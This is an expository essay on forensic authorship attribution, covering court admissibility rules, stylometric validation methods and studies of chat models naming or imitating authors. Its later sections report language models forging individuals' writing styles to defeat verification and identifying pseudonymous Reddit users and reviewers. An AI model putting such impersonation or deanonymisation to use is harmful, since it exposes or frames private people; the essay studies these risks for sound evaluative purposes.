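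Selznick found only two later authorship cases in which a judge excluded the linguist's evidence, in one case because it was irrelevant and in the other because it came too late. Neither decision was about the reliability of the field. Selznick reads this record as broad acceptance, but the sample is small and most testimony never leads to a published opinion. All of these rulings also predate the 2023 amendment. In *Kleiman* and *Dutcher*, the judges relied largely on cross-examination to expose any leap from the evidence to the conclusion. A judge today would first have to find that the opinion was probably a reliable application of the method, which might have changed the result.

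An opposing expert may not help much either. Selznick gives the example of a ransom note from the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby. The writer used "gut" for "good", gave "Mony" a capital letter and put the dollar sign after the number, all of which suggest a German speaker. But the same writer spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly while getting "where" and "police" wrong, which suggests someone faking bad English. Selznick thinks two linguists with only this note could reach opposite, tentative conclusions. No agreed standard would tell a jury which features should count for more. (There were in fact thirteen notes, which would have helped.)

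### England and Wales, and the cusum technique

Under the common law, English judges ask whether the jury needs help, whether the field is organised enough to count as a reliable body of knowledge, and whether the witness is qualified. They have no direct equivalent of Daubert, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test in 2011. The government declined to legislate, but from 2014 judges in criminal courts were told in practice directions to consider similar matters, including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and whether the expert followed established practice. The two systems are therefore now more alike than they appear, although England still relies more on cross-examination and the judge's directions to the jury.

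Andrew Morton, a Scottish minister who had studied the authorship of St Paul's letters, promoted the cusum technique from the late 1980s. Defence lawyers used it in English courts to argue that the police had added sentences to confessions, and the Court of Appeal heard cusum evidence in Tommy McCrossen's appeal in 1991.

The name is short for "cumulative sum". The analyst counts the words in each sentence, *wᵢ*, and the words that show some supposed habit, *hᵢ*, such as words of two or three letters plus words that begin with a vowel. After each sentence *k*, the analyst adds up how far the counts so far have departed from their averages:

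$$C_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w_i-\bar w),\qquad D_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h_i-\bar h)$$

The analyst then scales both lines to a similar height and draws them on one chart. If one person wrote everything, the lines should stay together. If they separate, someone else supposedly wrote the sentences around that point.

The lines would stay together if habit words made up exactly the same fraction of every sentence. In real writing the fraction varies by chance, and a running total accumulates the variation. If one author writes fifty sentences averaging twenty words, and each word independently has a 50% chance of being a habit word, the gap between the lines halfway through has a standard deviation of about eight words. Whether a gap of eight words looks large depends on the scale of the chart, which the analyst chose, and there was no agreed threshold for a real separation.

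Cusum soon did poorly in independent tests. David Canter, a psychologist, found in 1992 that the charts did not separate single-author texts from mixed ones. In 1993 the statisticians Michael Hilton and David Holmes replaced judgement by eye with a formal test, but the results were still unreliable. In a television challenge the same year, the technique failed to tell a convicted criminal's writing from that of the Lord Chief Justice. Judges in 1991 had no credible error rate for cusum to consider.

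English courts continued to accept some authorship evidence. In 2008 a jury convicted David Hodgson of murdering Jenny Nicholl after the linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared messages sent from her phone following her disappearance with the texting styles of both. The question in that case was much narrower, with two realistic candidates and plenty of known messages.

### Donald Foster's attributions

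Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, became famous in the 1990s for identifying anonymous authors by combining close reading with computer comparisons of vocabulary. In 1995 he declared that Shakespeare had written a 1612 funeral elegy signed "W.S.", and some editions of the complete works included it. In 1996 he named the journalist Joe Klein as the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about a presidential campaign. He was right, though a former speechwriter had already named Klein in a newspaper.

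Police in Boulder, Colorado, then sought his help with the murder of six-year-old JonBenét Ramsey, whose parents had reported finding a ransom note. In March 1998 Foster told the authorities that only JonBenét's mother, Patsy Ramsey, could have written it. But a year earlier he had written to Patsy that he knew she was innocent and would stake his reputation on it. He had also been sure that someone posting about the case online was JonBenét's half-brother, whom he had suspected of involvement. The district attorney's office discarded his analysis.

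A detective on the case later wrote that Foster had a record of 152 successes and no failures. That record is nearly worthless as an error rate unless somebody else knew the true author in each case and Foster did not. His most famous attribution turned out to be wrong. In 2002 the scholar Gilles Monsarrat argued that the elegy was by John Ford, a younger playwright, and Foster conceded, saying that he had not looked closely enough at Ford's work and had wrongly dismissed him as a candidate. This is the open-set problem from the example of the teacher's shared folder, because the best match among the people under serious consideration was the wrong person.

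Foster advised the FBI on the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In October 2003 he published an article in *Vanity Fair* about Steven Hatfill, a virologist whom the attorney general had called a "person of interest". Foster tried to match Hatfill's travels with the postmarks on the letters, and drew on old interviews and Hatfill's unpublished novel about a bioterrorist attack. Much of this was ordinary circumstantial reasoning, but Foster's reputation as a literary detective gave it authority. Hatfill sued Foster, Vassar and the publishers for $10 million for defamation. Condé Nast, which owns *Vanity Fair*, settled in 2007 for an undisclosed sum. The Justice Department later concluded that another government scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters. Ivins died before anyone charged him.

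Foster never had to defend either attribution before a jury. Rule 702 did not protect Patsy Ramsey or Hatfill, because the harm came through investigators and the press. Most people who ask a chatbot who wrote something also do so outside legal proceedings.

### A model's answer without an expert

If a linguist relies on a model's output, Rule 702 covers the linguist's testimony. The law is much less clear when a witness simply repeats the model's output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no American evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). According to a National Law Review article, parties offering AI output now usually have to satisfy only the rules on relevance and authentication, with no real hearing on reliability. A judge who notices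 the problem can still exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful.

The committee that drafts federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to any machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the proposed text.

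Comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward. Furman reports that the committee instead drafted a stricter version, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could replace the expert only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also get advance notice.

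Under the accompanying draft note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system under sufficiently similar conditions, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators have had access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the method unreliable. The party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert explain the training and show, for example through validation studies, that errors are rare.

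None of this is law, and it may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on questions including whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

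Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them out of court, and he would extend this to what an AI told them. Some AI statements would still be admitted, as some human hearsay is. The committee considered the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a program. That is a fair objection to relying on cross-examination, but a court could still exclude the program's statement, as it normally would if a human speaker never came to court.

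### A chat model under the Daubert factors

Suppose the unsigned essay in the teacher's folder libels a colleague, who sues one of the pupils. The main evidence is a chat model's output naming that pupil as the author.

Desai and colleagues showed that the method can be tested. But success depends so heavily on the model's familiarity with the author that a good score on published authors is almost no evidence that it can recognise a schoolgirl's writing. If the model was also given her in-class essay, the court would need tests of verification instead.

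A journal may take longer to review a study of a language model than the company takes to replace the model, so peer-reviewed evidence will often concern an older version. A court could reasonably prefer a careful unreviewed study of the version that was used to a reviewed study of a different version. It would still need to know which version produced the answer, and a saved chat may not show that.

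The error rate has to be for the model version and task at issue. Claude Fable 5.2's 27% accuracy on public texts would be far too low for a court. The court also needs to know how often the model's confident answers are wrong. Wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence made up only 0.3% of all its answers, but that figure is compatible with very different error rates. If the model was that confident in 10% of its answers, 3% of those were wrong, but if it was that confident in only 1%, 30% were wrong.

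A casual chat does worst on standards. No accepted protocol specifies the wording of the question, the settings, the number of attempts or what else the model may see. Desai and colleagues found that both the wording and the application used could affect the results. If the plaintiff asked five times and kept the answer he liked, the court might never find out. A laboratory could solve most of these problems with a fixed prompt, a clean session and a complete log.

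There is also little sign that language models have gained general acceptance for attribution. Mikros, reviewing research on their use in forensic linguistics, sees promise but treats the findings as signs of where the field is heading, not as a settled consensus. He also doubts that current AI-text detectors would meet the Daubert standard, partly because they produce false positives on non-native writers and because people can evade them by swapping letters for lookalike characters. The best recent model's very low false positive rate weakens the first objection, at least for texts like those in the test.

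The pupil's lawyer could cross-examine the person who typed the prompt, but that person could describe only what they typed, not why the model answered as it did. Asking the model for its reasons would produce more text, which may not describe what led to the answer. The lawyer could run the same question again and show the jury any contradictory answers, and the draft note to Rule 707 anticipates such attacks. An expert who had validated the model could answer questions about the tests. Without such an expert, the lawyer couldn't properly question the source of the accusation, and a judge applying Rule 702 should exclude the model's statement.

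A party that offers a chat model's opinion without an error rate has much less of an excuse than one that offers a linguist's. Stylistic linguists have testified for years without error rates, but courts excuse some human experts from measurement because measuring them is impractical. Few linguists could work through 10,000 blind cases, and nobody would pay them to, while a chat model can do it in days. This difference also weakens the argument that, under *Kumho Tire*, a model could perhaps be judged on its "experience" because it has processed far more writing than any linguist.

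## What validation studies found about forensic stylometry

Unlike most testimony about style, computational stylometry has a public record of tests on texts with known authors. Much of that record comes from PAN, a series of competitions on digital text forensics that began in 2007. Teams submit programs, and the organisers score them on texts the teams have not seen. The authorship verification tasks are the most relevant here.

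Koppel and Winter's Impostors Method did best in the early years. To use it on the unsigned essay, the teacher would collect essays by many other people, the "impostors". A program then repeatedly compares the unsigned essay with the in-class essay and the impostors, each time ignoring a random part of the features it counts. If the in-class essay keeps coming out closest, the same pupil probably wrote both. Koppel and Winter got this to work on texts as short as 500 words. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* recounts that variants of the method won competitions in 2013 and 2014, and that two later comparisons ranked it at or near the top. The 2015 winner was a small neural language model that predicted the next character, so language models were useful for verification years before they were used in chatbots.

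Ainsworth and Juola present this kind of testing as a model for other forensic sciences. Grant agrees that the PAN competitions have improved the methods but denies that they validate the methods for use in court. The competitions mostly score answers as right or wrong, while a court needs to know how strong the evidence is, and the texts are unlike those in criminal cases. Grant thinks the organisers could fix both problems.

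### When the topic or genre changes

If each author in the test set writes about different things, a program can do well in such a test by recognising the subject instead of the author's style. Methods that count short runs of characters are especially prone to this. The run "f th" occurs in "if the" and "of the", which reflect grammar, but also in "grief therapy", so a program might link a suspect to a letter because the letter and the suspect's own writing both mention grief therapy. Researchers found biases of this kind in PAN's 2014 and 2015 competitions, and the organisers have taken them into account since 2020. According to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, one large study of texts from differing domains found that methods based on short character runs did no better than chance.

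The usual remedy is to hide the subject matter before the analysis. POSNoise replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech and keeps the grammatical words, so "the teacher found an essay" becomes roughly "the NOUN VERB an NOUN". Its developers, Halvani and Graner, found that this clearly improved results when the texts came from different domains and often worsened them when they shared one. They argued that the second result supported using POSNoise in forensic work, because some of the lost accuracy had come from topic.

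Genre is harder to hide. In a 2021 study, Halvani ran the Impostors Method on chat logs and varied only the impostors. Accuracy was 92% when the impostors were also chat logs, 74% when they were blog posts, and 54%, close to chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. The teacher's case shows why. If she used newspaper articles as impostors, almost any pupil's essay would look closer to the unsigned one than the articles would, because both are school essays.

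### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Accuracy figures count a narrow "yes" the same as an overwhelming one. Researchers who want to report the strength of the evidence instead calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if one author wrote the texts with how probable it is if two did. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison*, by Shunichi Ishihara and colleagues, describes the procedure, which requires three separate collections of texts.

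First, a program scores the pair of texts. Ishihara's team counted the 140 most common words and punctuation marks in each. The score rises as the two sets of counts become more similar, and falls if that similarity is common in a reference collection of other people's writing.

The score looks like a likelihood ratio, but its size usually can't be trusted. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare it to a weather forecast. If rain follows only 60% of the forecasts that gave a 70% chance of it, the forecasts need correcting. So the second step is to score many pairs with known answers and use them to find the best correction, normally by logistic regression:

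$$\log LR = \alpha + \beta x$$

Here *x* is the raw score, α shifts it and β scales it. After a good correction, results of about 10 occur ten times as often among same-author pairs as among different-author pairs.

The third step grades the corrected results on a fresh set of pairs. The standard grade is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{llr}=\frac{\bar{s}+\bar{d}}{2},\qquad s=\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right),\qquad d=\log_2(1+LR)$$

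Here *s* is the penalty for a same-author pair, *d* is the penalty for a different-author pair, and the bars mark the average over all pairs of each kind. The penalty is small when the likelihood ratio favours the correct answer, and it grows the more strongly the ratio favours the wrong one. If two different people wrote the texts, a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a single author gets a penalty of 3.46, and a ratio of 100 gets 6.66. A ratio of 1/100, which strongly favours different authors, gets only 0.01.

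A cost of 0 would mean that the method always gave infinitely strong evidence for the right answer. A method that gave a likelihood ratio of 1 every time, which would be no help to the court, would have a cost of 1. Above 1, the court would do better to ignore the results. Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as a good value between 0 and 1. A yes/no test that errs equally often in both directions, and whose likelihood ratios are correct for that error rate, would have a cost of 0.08 if it was wrong 1% of the time, 0.47 at 10% and 0.72 at 20%.

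The cost also splits into two parts, which measure how well the method separates same-author from different-author pairs and how far its stated strengths are from the true ones.

### Validating on the wrong topics

Ishihara's team used this grade to test two requirements that other forensic sciences already impose: a validation should reproduce the conditions of the case and use data relevant to it. They imagined a case in which the disputed text was about beauty products and the suspect's known writing was about films and television. The texts were Amazon reviews of about 700 to 800 words, and each combination of topics had 1,776 same-author pairs and 1,776 different-author pairs.

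One experiment validated the method on several combinations of topics, as an expert might if nothing closer to the case was available. Another always tested it on the beauty and film pairs but took the reference and correction data from the other combinations. The figures below are average costs.

| Topics of the data used | Cost when validated on these topics | Cost in the imagined case when these topics supply the reference and correction data |
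|---|---|---|
| Beauty; films and television | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Groceries; mobile phones | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Home and kitchen; electronics | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| Any topics, at random | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The kitchen and electronics data gave the best result in validation and the worst in the case. An expert who relied on them throughout would have reported a cost of 0.53, comparable to a yes/no test that is wrong 12% of the time, for evidence that was worse than no evidence. Even with the right data, the cost was 0.78, comparable to an error rate of about 23%. A random mixture of topics was also misleading, though it might seem the cautious choice.

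The wrong data barely affected the method's ability to separate the pairs. Nearly all of the error it introduced was in the stated strength of the evidence. Kitchen appliances and electronics are similar subjects, so one person's reviews of them probably look more alike than her reviews of a lipstick and a film. A correction based on the easier pairs would then set the expected similarity of a true match too high. If the validation data are harder than the case, the correction could set it too low.

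The study used one statistical model and one kind of text, so the exact figures would differ with other models or kinds of text. Topic is also only one of the ways two texts can differ. But the experiment shows that a single published accuracy figure can't establish that a method is reliable in every case. Even the properly matched version sometimes gave likelihood ratios that favored the wrong conclusion by a factor of up to about 100.

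### LambdaG

LambdaG, by Andrea Nini and colleagues, is one of the best-tested recent methods. It first masks the subject matter with POSNoise. It then builds a small model of the suspect's grammar by counting which grammatical words and labels follow which in the suspect's known writing, and builds similar models from other people's writing. For each token *tᵢ* of the disputed text, it compares the probabilities under the two kinds of model and adds up the results. In outline,

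$$\lambda_G=\sum_i \log\frac{P(t_i\mid \text{preceding tokens, suspect's grammar})}{P(t_i\mid \text{preceding tokens, reference grammar})}$$

A positive total points to the suspect as the author. These models are technically language models, but they are tiny and can't answer questions about who wrote a text.

Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on twelve datasets against seven other methods. It performed best overall, ahead of several neural networks, and small changes to the reference population made little difference. They attribute its performance to each person's grammar being a "behavioral biometric", like a gait. The results are consistent with that theory but don't establish it, because a method can tell a few dozen or a few hundred authors apart without everyone's grammar being unique.

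An analyst can also show which phrases in the disputed text raised or lowered the total, which is useful in court. Grant describes an English dispute over a will in which the judge disregarded a heavily computational analysis, apparently in part because the expert couldn't explain how it produced its result.

The raw total is still not a usable likelihood ratio. It tends to overstate the evidence when a text is long or repetitive. If a pupil writes "on the other hand" nine times, the sum counts one habit as nine pieces of evidence. The correction step is the usual remedy, but it needs pairs of texts that resemble the case, and real threats or blackmail letters are scarce. The expert also has to decide how to assemble the pairs, and different reasonable choices can give different answers.

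Barlow and colleagues tried to replace this step with either of two adjustments. One scales the total for the length of the text, and the other, the Hapax Correction, uses a measure of how much of the text is unique relative to its size. They tested both on fifteen collections, including emails, tweets and academic papers, at lengths from 100 to 9,500 tokens. The Hapax Correction beat logistic regression in 45% of tests and came within 5% of it in more than half of the rest, so it was better or nearly as good about three-quarters of the time. An expert who used it would need one fewer collection of texts, but would still need reference texts and a set of known cases to show that the method works. Nini co-wrote both studies, so tests by researchers with no stake in LambdaG would be useful.

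### Validating the protocol for a case

Grant argues that testing a program is not enough, because much of what can go wrong in a case happens outside it. Someone has to decide whether the list of candidates is complete, whether the text has a single author, which known writings to use and how to state the conclusion. Grant therefore wants researchers to write a protocol, a fixed procedure covering all these decisions, for each common type of case. One protocol might cover short messages with a few candidates, and another might cover emails of 50 to 250 words. Several analysts would then apply each protocol to cases with known answers to measure its error rate.

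The dispute over the Yukos oil company shows why the early decisions matter. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay the company's former owners $50 billion. Russia's challenge to the award relied partly on an analysis by the linguist Carole Chaski, who concluded that an assistant to the tribunal had written more than half of its sections. Grant and Malcolm Coulthard, who wrote reports criticising the analysis, objected that it assumed one author per section, although several people usually contribute to a legal judgment. The Hague Court of Appeal agreed in 2020 that this was a problem, and reinstated the award. It also held that the assistant's drafting didn't matter, since the arbitrators had taken responsibility for the text. A low error rate on single-author documents would not have addressed either point.

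Patrick Juola's 2021 computational protocol sets out how to decide whether two blog posts have the same author. Grant sees it as progress because it specifies a procedure that others can test, but it does not address his other concerns, such as bias from knowing about the case.

His own outline for cases with a few candidates is meant to limit that bias. A case manager deals with the police or lawyers and keeps the background of the case from the analyst. The analyst sees only the known writings at first and makes a final list of the habits that distinguish the candidates. If there is enough material, the analyst tests the list on known texts that the manager held back, and only afterwards sees the disputed text. A school could do something similar with little effort. The teacher has read the unsigned essay and may already suspect someone, but a colleague who hasn't read it could first go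 through all 25 in-class essays.

Ishihara's team goes further and thinks most cases will need their own validation with purpose-built data, because every case combines topic, genre and medium differently. Grant's compromise is to test a method generally, then check that it can tell apart the possible authors in the case at hand. He says nobody should use a stylometric method in a case without this second check. The check works for a closed set of possible authors, but if anyone might have written the text, there is no complete list of people to check.

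Stylometry can suggest names even when there are no suspects. In one experiment Grant describes, a program searched posts by 114,000 online forum members for the author of a single message. In 48% of trials, the top thirty results included another post by the same person. With 588,000 people, this fell to 19%. Such a list might help an investigator, but nearly all the names on it would be wrong.

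### Short texts and untested opinions

Real cases tend to involve less text than the experiments. The criminal texts that linguists at Germany's federal police office examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248 words, and most had fewer than 200. Standard methods work poorly below about 500 words. The teacher's 800-word essay is long by comparison. Having many known messages can make up for the shortness of each one, as often happens with texts from a phone.

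Data from comparable writers are also scarce. In earlier simulations, Ishihara found that samples from 40 to 60 people were enough to separate authors about as well as possible, and that having too few mainly distorted the stated strength of the evidence. A class of 25 is smaller than that. The tests described here with named collections used English texts. Cammarota, Bozza and colleagues (2024), in *Stylometry and forensic science*, note that the best length for character sequences depends on the language, so settings that work in English may not work in Turkish.

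Their review found over a thousand proposed markers of style, and no agreement on which are best or how to analyse them. They also cite the stylometry researcher Stamatatos, who warned that studies often use long texts in the same genre and on similar topics, which makes methods look better than they would in casework. A similar problem has appeared in forensic voice comparison, where researchers retested a system under the conditions of a case in which an expert had used it. It performed markedly worse than the figures given to the court had indicated.

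Many linguists still testify without such figures. Grant wrote in 2022 that most authorship evidence in court appeared to rest on an expert's own reading of the texts, and that practitioners rarely published their procedures. He knew of no reported case in which a linguist had given a numerical likelihood ratio for a text.

Grant includes himself in the criticism. In 2004 London police gave him forty hours to establish whether Dhiren Barot had written a document about attacks with gas-filled limousines. Grant's team said that Barot had, using features nobody had validated, and prosecutors charged Barot on that evidence alone. Barot pleaded guilty. Grant still believes the attribution was right, but admits he may be biased, and says that even in 2022 he would have had no validated protocol. The guilty plea supports the attribution in this case, but doesn't show how often the same approach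 would have picked the wrong person.

### Imitation by language models

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and then sent her family and friends emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her habit of using semicolons, but linguists saw that he put them in grammatically different places. A language model might imitate someone's writing more closely.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested whether GPT-4o could imitate a person's writing well enough to fool authorship verification methods. They gave the model samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite somebody else's text in that person's style. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them. They then ran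 six verification methods, including LambdaG, on the rewritten texts.

The methods rejected most of GPT-4o's forgeries, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. One neural network, AdHominem, was often undecided. LambdaG and a version of the Impostors Method rejected the forgeries slightly less often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Other methods rejected the forgeries more often than those genuine texts, and on emails the rate for a neural network called LUAR was 69% higher. Zeng and Nini suggest that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied, because it repeated itself less than people do.

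That 69% is less reassuring than it sounds. LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the real emails by the wrong person, since no rejection rate can exceed 100%. It was good at spotting GPT-4o but poor at telling colleagues apart. All of the forgeries were also versions of just three source texts, one for each kind of writing.

Some newer models have had limited success at imitating individual authors. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by an Amazon customer and asked it to imitate the customer in a review of a different kind of product. A forgery succeeded if its LUAR distance from the customer's real reviews was below the cut-off that best separated same-author from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5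 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and the other three never.

Gemini's forgeries relied largely on copying. They contained about 700 exact sentence matches with the samples under each type of prompt, even when the prompt told Gemini not to copy. Genuine reviews by the same customers had 58 such matches with one another. An examiner would catch many of these forgeries by comparing the sentences, but not by looking only at the LUAR result.

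The customers were also unusually easy to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara had picked the 100 most consistent writers out of 2,144, and five of the six models imitated the more consistent writers more closely. But an examiner could catch more forgeries by using a stricter cut-off for such writers. The average distance between these customers' real reviews was 0.13, the cut-off was 0.26, and Gemini's forgeries averaged 0.30.

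Both studies deliberately tested low-effort forgery by someone who only types a prompt. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks, using openly available models, fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time when imitating a particular person and up to 92% when only hiding who had written a text. Hiding is probably easier because any change of style will do, while impersonation requires matching a particular style. A pupil who had a model reword her abusive essay could therefore make a finding of "different author" almost useless as evidence, even if she could not convincingly frame a classmate.

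## Tests of models asked to name or match human authors

Stylometric programs compare a disputed text with known writing by a suspect. When someone asks a chat model who wrote a text, the model usually gets no suspect or writing sample, so it has to find a name in what it learned in training. The author could be anyone, which makes this the broadest kind of open-set problem.

Desai and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models recognised well-known authors from their prose but struggled with less popular ones. Their own experiments, published in November 2026, show that the newest models also recognise many little-known writers, including academic reviewers and pseudonymous Reddit users.

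### One text and no candidates

The model saw a single text and had to explain its answer, as in the team's tests on machine text. This time it had to name an author, even when unsure, and state a confidence from 0 to 1.

The main risk is that the model has already seen a signed copy of the text and only has to remember it. For the same reason, naming the author of a well-known quotation is a different and easier task. The team guarded against this in two ways. First, they used texts that had never been public. Most were reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, with 15,136 reviews by 3,342 researchers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped to run the conference, had ethics approval to study them. He ran these tests alone, and his colleagues never saw the reviews. Six researchers, four of them co-authors of the study, contributed another 398 of their own reviews.

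Second, the team used texts that appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model can't have been trained on them. Claude Fable 5.2 came out shortly after the team finished collecting the texts, but its stated knowledge cutoff is in June. The team removed bylines, biographies and usernames, but left some indirect clues, such as reviewers' references to their own papers.

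The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| Other unpublished reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 9% |
| Signed public reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 23% |
| Stories | 206 | 32% | 20% | 23% |
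| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 5% |

A blind guess would almost never be right, so even the lowest of these figures is remarkable. But some of the scoring was generous. For a research paper, naming any one of the co-authors counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the team accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Requiring exact matches lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55% to 50%.

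The figure for public reviews is low because it includes 770 that Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, labelled as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of fewer than 4% of those. It named the reviewer of 39% of the others, and 78% of the reviewers for journals in the *Nature* family.

On Reddit, Fable 5.2's accuracy varied widely with the user's activity and the forum. It named the writer of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, 13% by people with 1 to 50 posts, and 2% by people with none. It named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. The most active users also supplied more of the comments, so counting each user equally lowers the average from 31% to 24%.

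The pattern for fiction is similar. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, but it named the author of 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. It also did better on longer stories, identifying the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

### How much of this is style?

A stylometrist would object that the models may be recognising the subject rather than the writing style. If only four people study a question, the subject of a paper about it is almost enough to identify its author.

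Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled as human-written. When the model saw only five keywords and had to name two researchers who work on the topic, it named a co-author 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text. Subject matter therefore accounts for a lot of the success on papers. It accounts for much less on reviews, where Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and 28% of the time from the review itself.

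That still doesn't prove the model was using style, because a review can contain other clues. Of the 1,559 public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those cases and in 17% of the rest. The team could not run these checks on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval didn't cover them, so it is unknown how much of the headline 55% comes from style and how much from citations and favorite topics.

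In another experiment, the team had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts in a different style while keeping their content, to make their authors harder to identify. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the 398 unpublished reviews fell from 41% to about 16%, which suggests that wording matters a great deal for reviews. On papers, it fell only from 35% to 31%.

The clues a model relies on matter when its answer is used as evidence, though they may not matter to someone who only wants the right name. If a model relies on subject matter, it may attribute an essay on a specialist's favourite topic to that specialist, whoever wrote it. It would also be a mistake to count the model's answer and the suspect's known interest in the topic as separate pieces of evidence.

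### Familiarity

The best predictor of success was how familiar the model rated the writer, on a scale from 0 to 3. The team averaged two ratings for each name.

Opus 5.5 identified the author for 40 of 71 stories by writers whose familiarity it rated at least 1.5, but for only 1 of 135 stories by other writers. On Reddit, it identified the account for 44% of comments by accounts rated at least 1.5 and 4% of comments by accounts rated lower. Its familiarity ratings also predicted which accounts it would identify better than the number of recent posts, an outside measure of exposure. When one identified and one unidentified account are chosen at random, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and more recent posts 78% of the time.

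The ratings seem to reflect how much a person has written in public, because they carry over from one model to another. Opus 5.5's results on stories differed just as sharply between high- and low-rated authors when the team used Argon's ratings.

A low rating doesn't guarantee anonymity. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for accounts it had rated below 1.5. Fable 5.2 was also more accurate when set to reason for longer. On accounts that were only slightly familiar to it, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. On accounts it rated as unfamiliar, its accuracy was 8% at the highest setting and zero at all the others.

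A high familiarity rating also doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise an author's writing. In the experiment on imitating Reddit users, Opus 5.5 rated 385 accounts as familiar but failed to recognise 219 of them from their real comments.

The teacher with the unsigned essay could start with a quick check of whether any of her 25 pupils are familiar to the model. If none are, she can expect no useful answer from asking it who wrote the essay. The check is much less useful after the model has named someone. The people a model names by mistake are presumably familiar to it too, so a high familiarity rating does little to show that the name is right.

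### Wrong names

When a model is unfamiliar with an author, a prompt that requires a name will nearly always produce a wrong one. To measure this effect, Desai and colleagues gave 500 public reviews and 500 Reddit comments, chosen to include more familiar writers than usual, to Fable 5.2 with two prompts. One was the detailed prompt from the main experiments, and the other asked only who wrote the text and how confident the model was.

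| Texts and prompt | Named someone | Named the right person | Names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, detailed prompt | 442 | 134 | 30% |
| Reviews, short question | 294 | 128 | 44% |
| Reddit, detailed prompt | 480 | 181 | 38% |
| Reddit, short question | 296 | 157 | 53% |

Over the 1,000 texts, the short question reduced wrong names from 607 to 305 and right names only from 315 to 285. The prompts differed in more than one way, so the detailed prompt's demand for an answer may not explain the whole gap. But most of the extra names it produced were wrong, so it is better suited to testing what a model can do than to making a decision about a person.

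How the model was accessed made an even bigger difference. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application, the short question produced only 98 names, of which 69 were right. Most of the refusals mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person. The refusals also removed most of the correct answers, so testing a model this way would badly underestimate its ability.

The paper doesn't report who the wrongly named people were, which is a serious gap because they would suffer from the error. Research by Wyss and Overdorf on social-media posts, cited in Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, suggests who they might be. When the true author was missing from the list, an attribution program tended to choose someone from the same demographic group as the true author. A wrong name may therefore look plausible to people who know the real author.

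The harm this does depends on the setting. A teacher will dismiss a model's claim that Joyce Carol Oates wrote a pupil's essay. But if a manager pastes in an anonymous complaint, the model might name the one employee who keeps a blog, and the manager might believe it.

### Confidence and repeated answers

A user who sees only one answer can use the model's stated confidence to judge it. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 27%, which implies that only about 7% of the remaining answers were right. Only 0.3% of all answers, or roughly ten, were wrong at a stated confidence of 80% or more.

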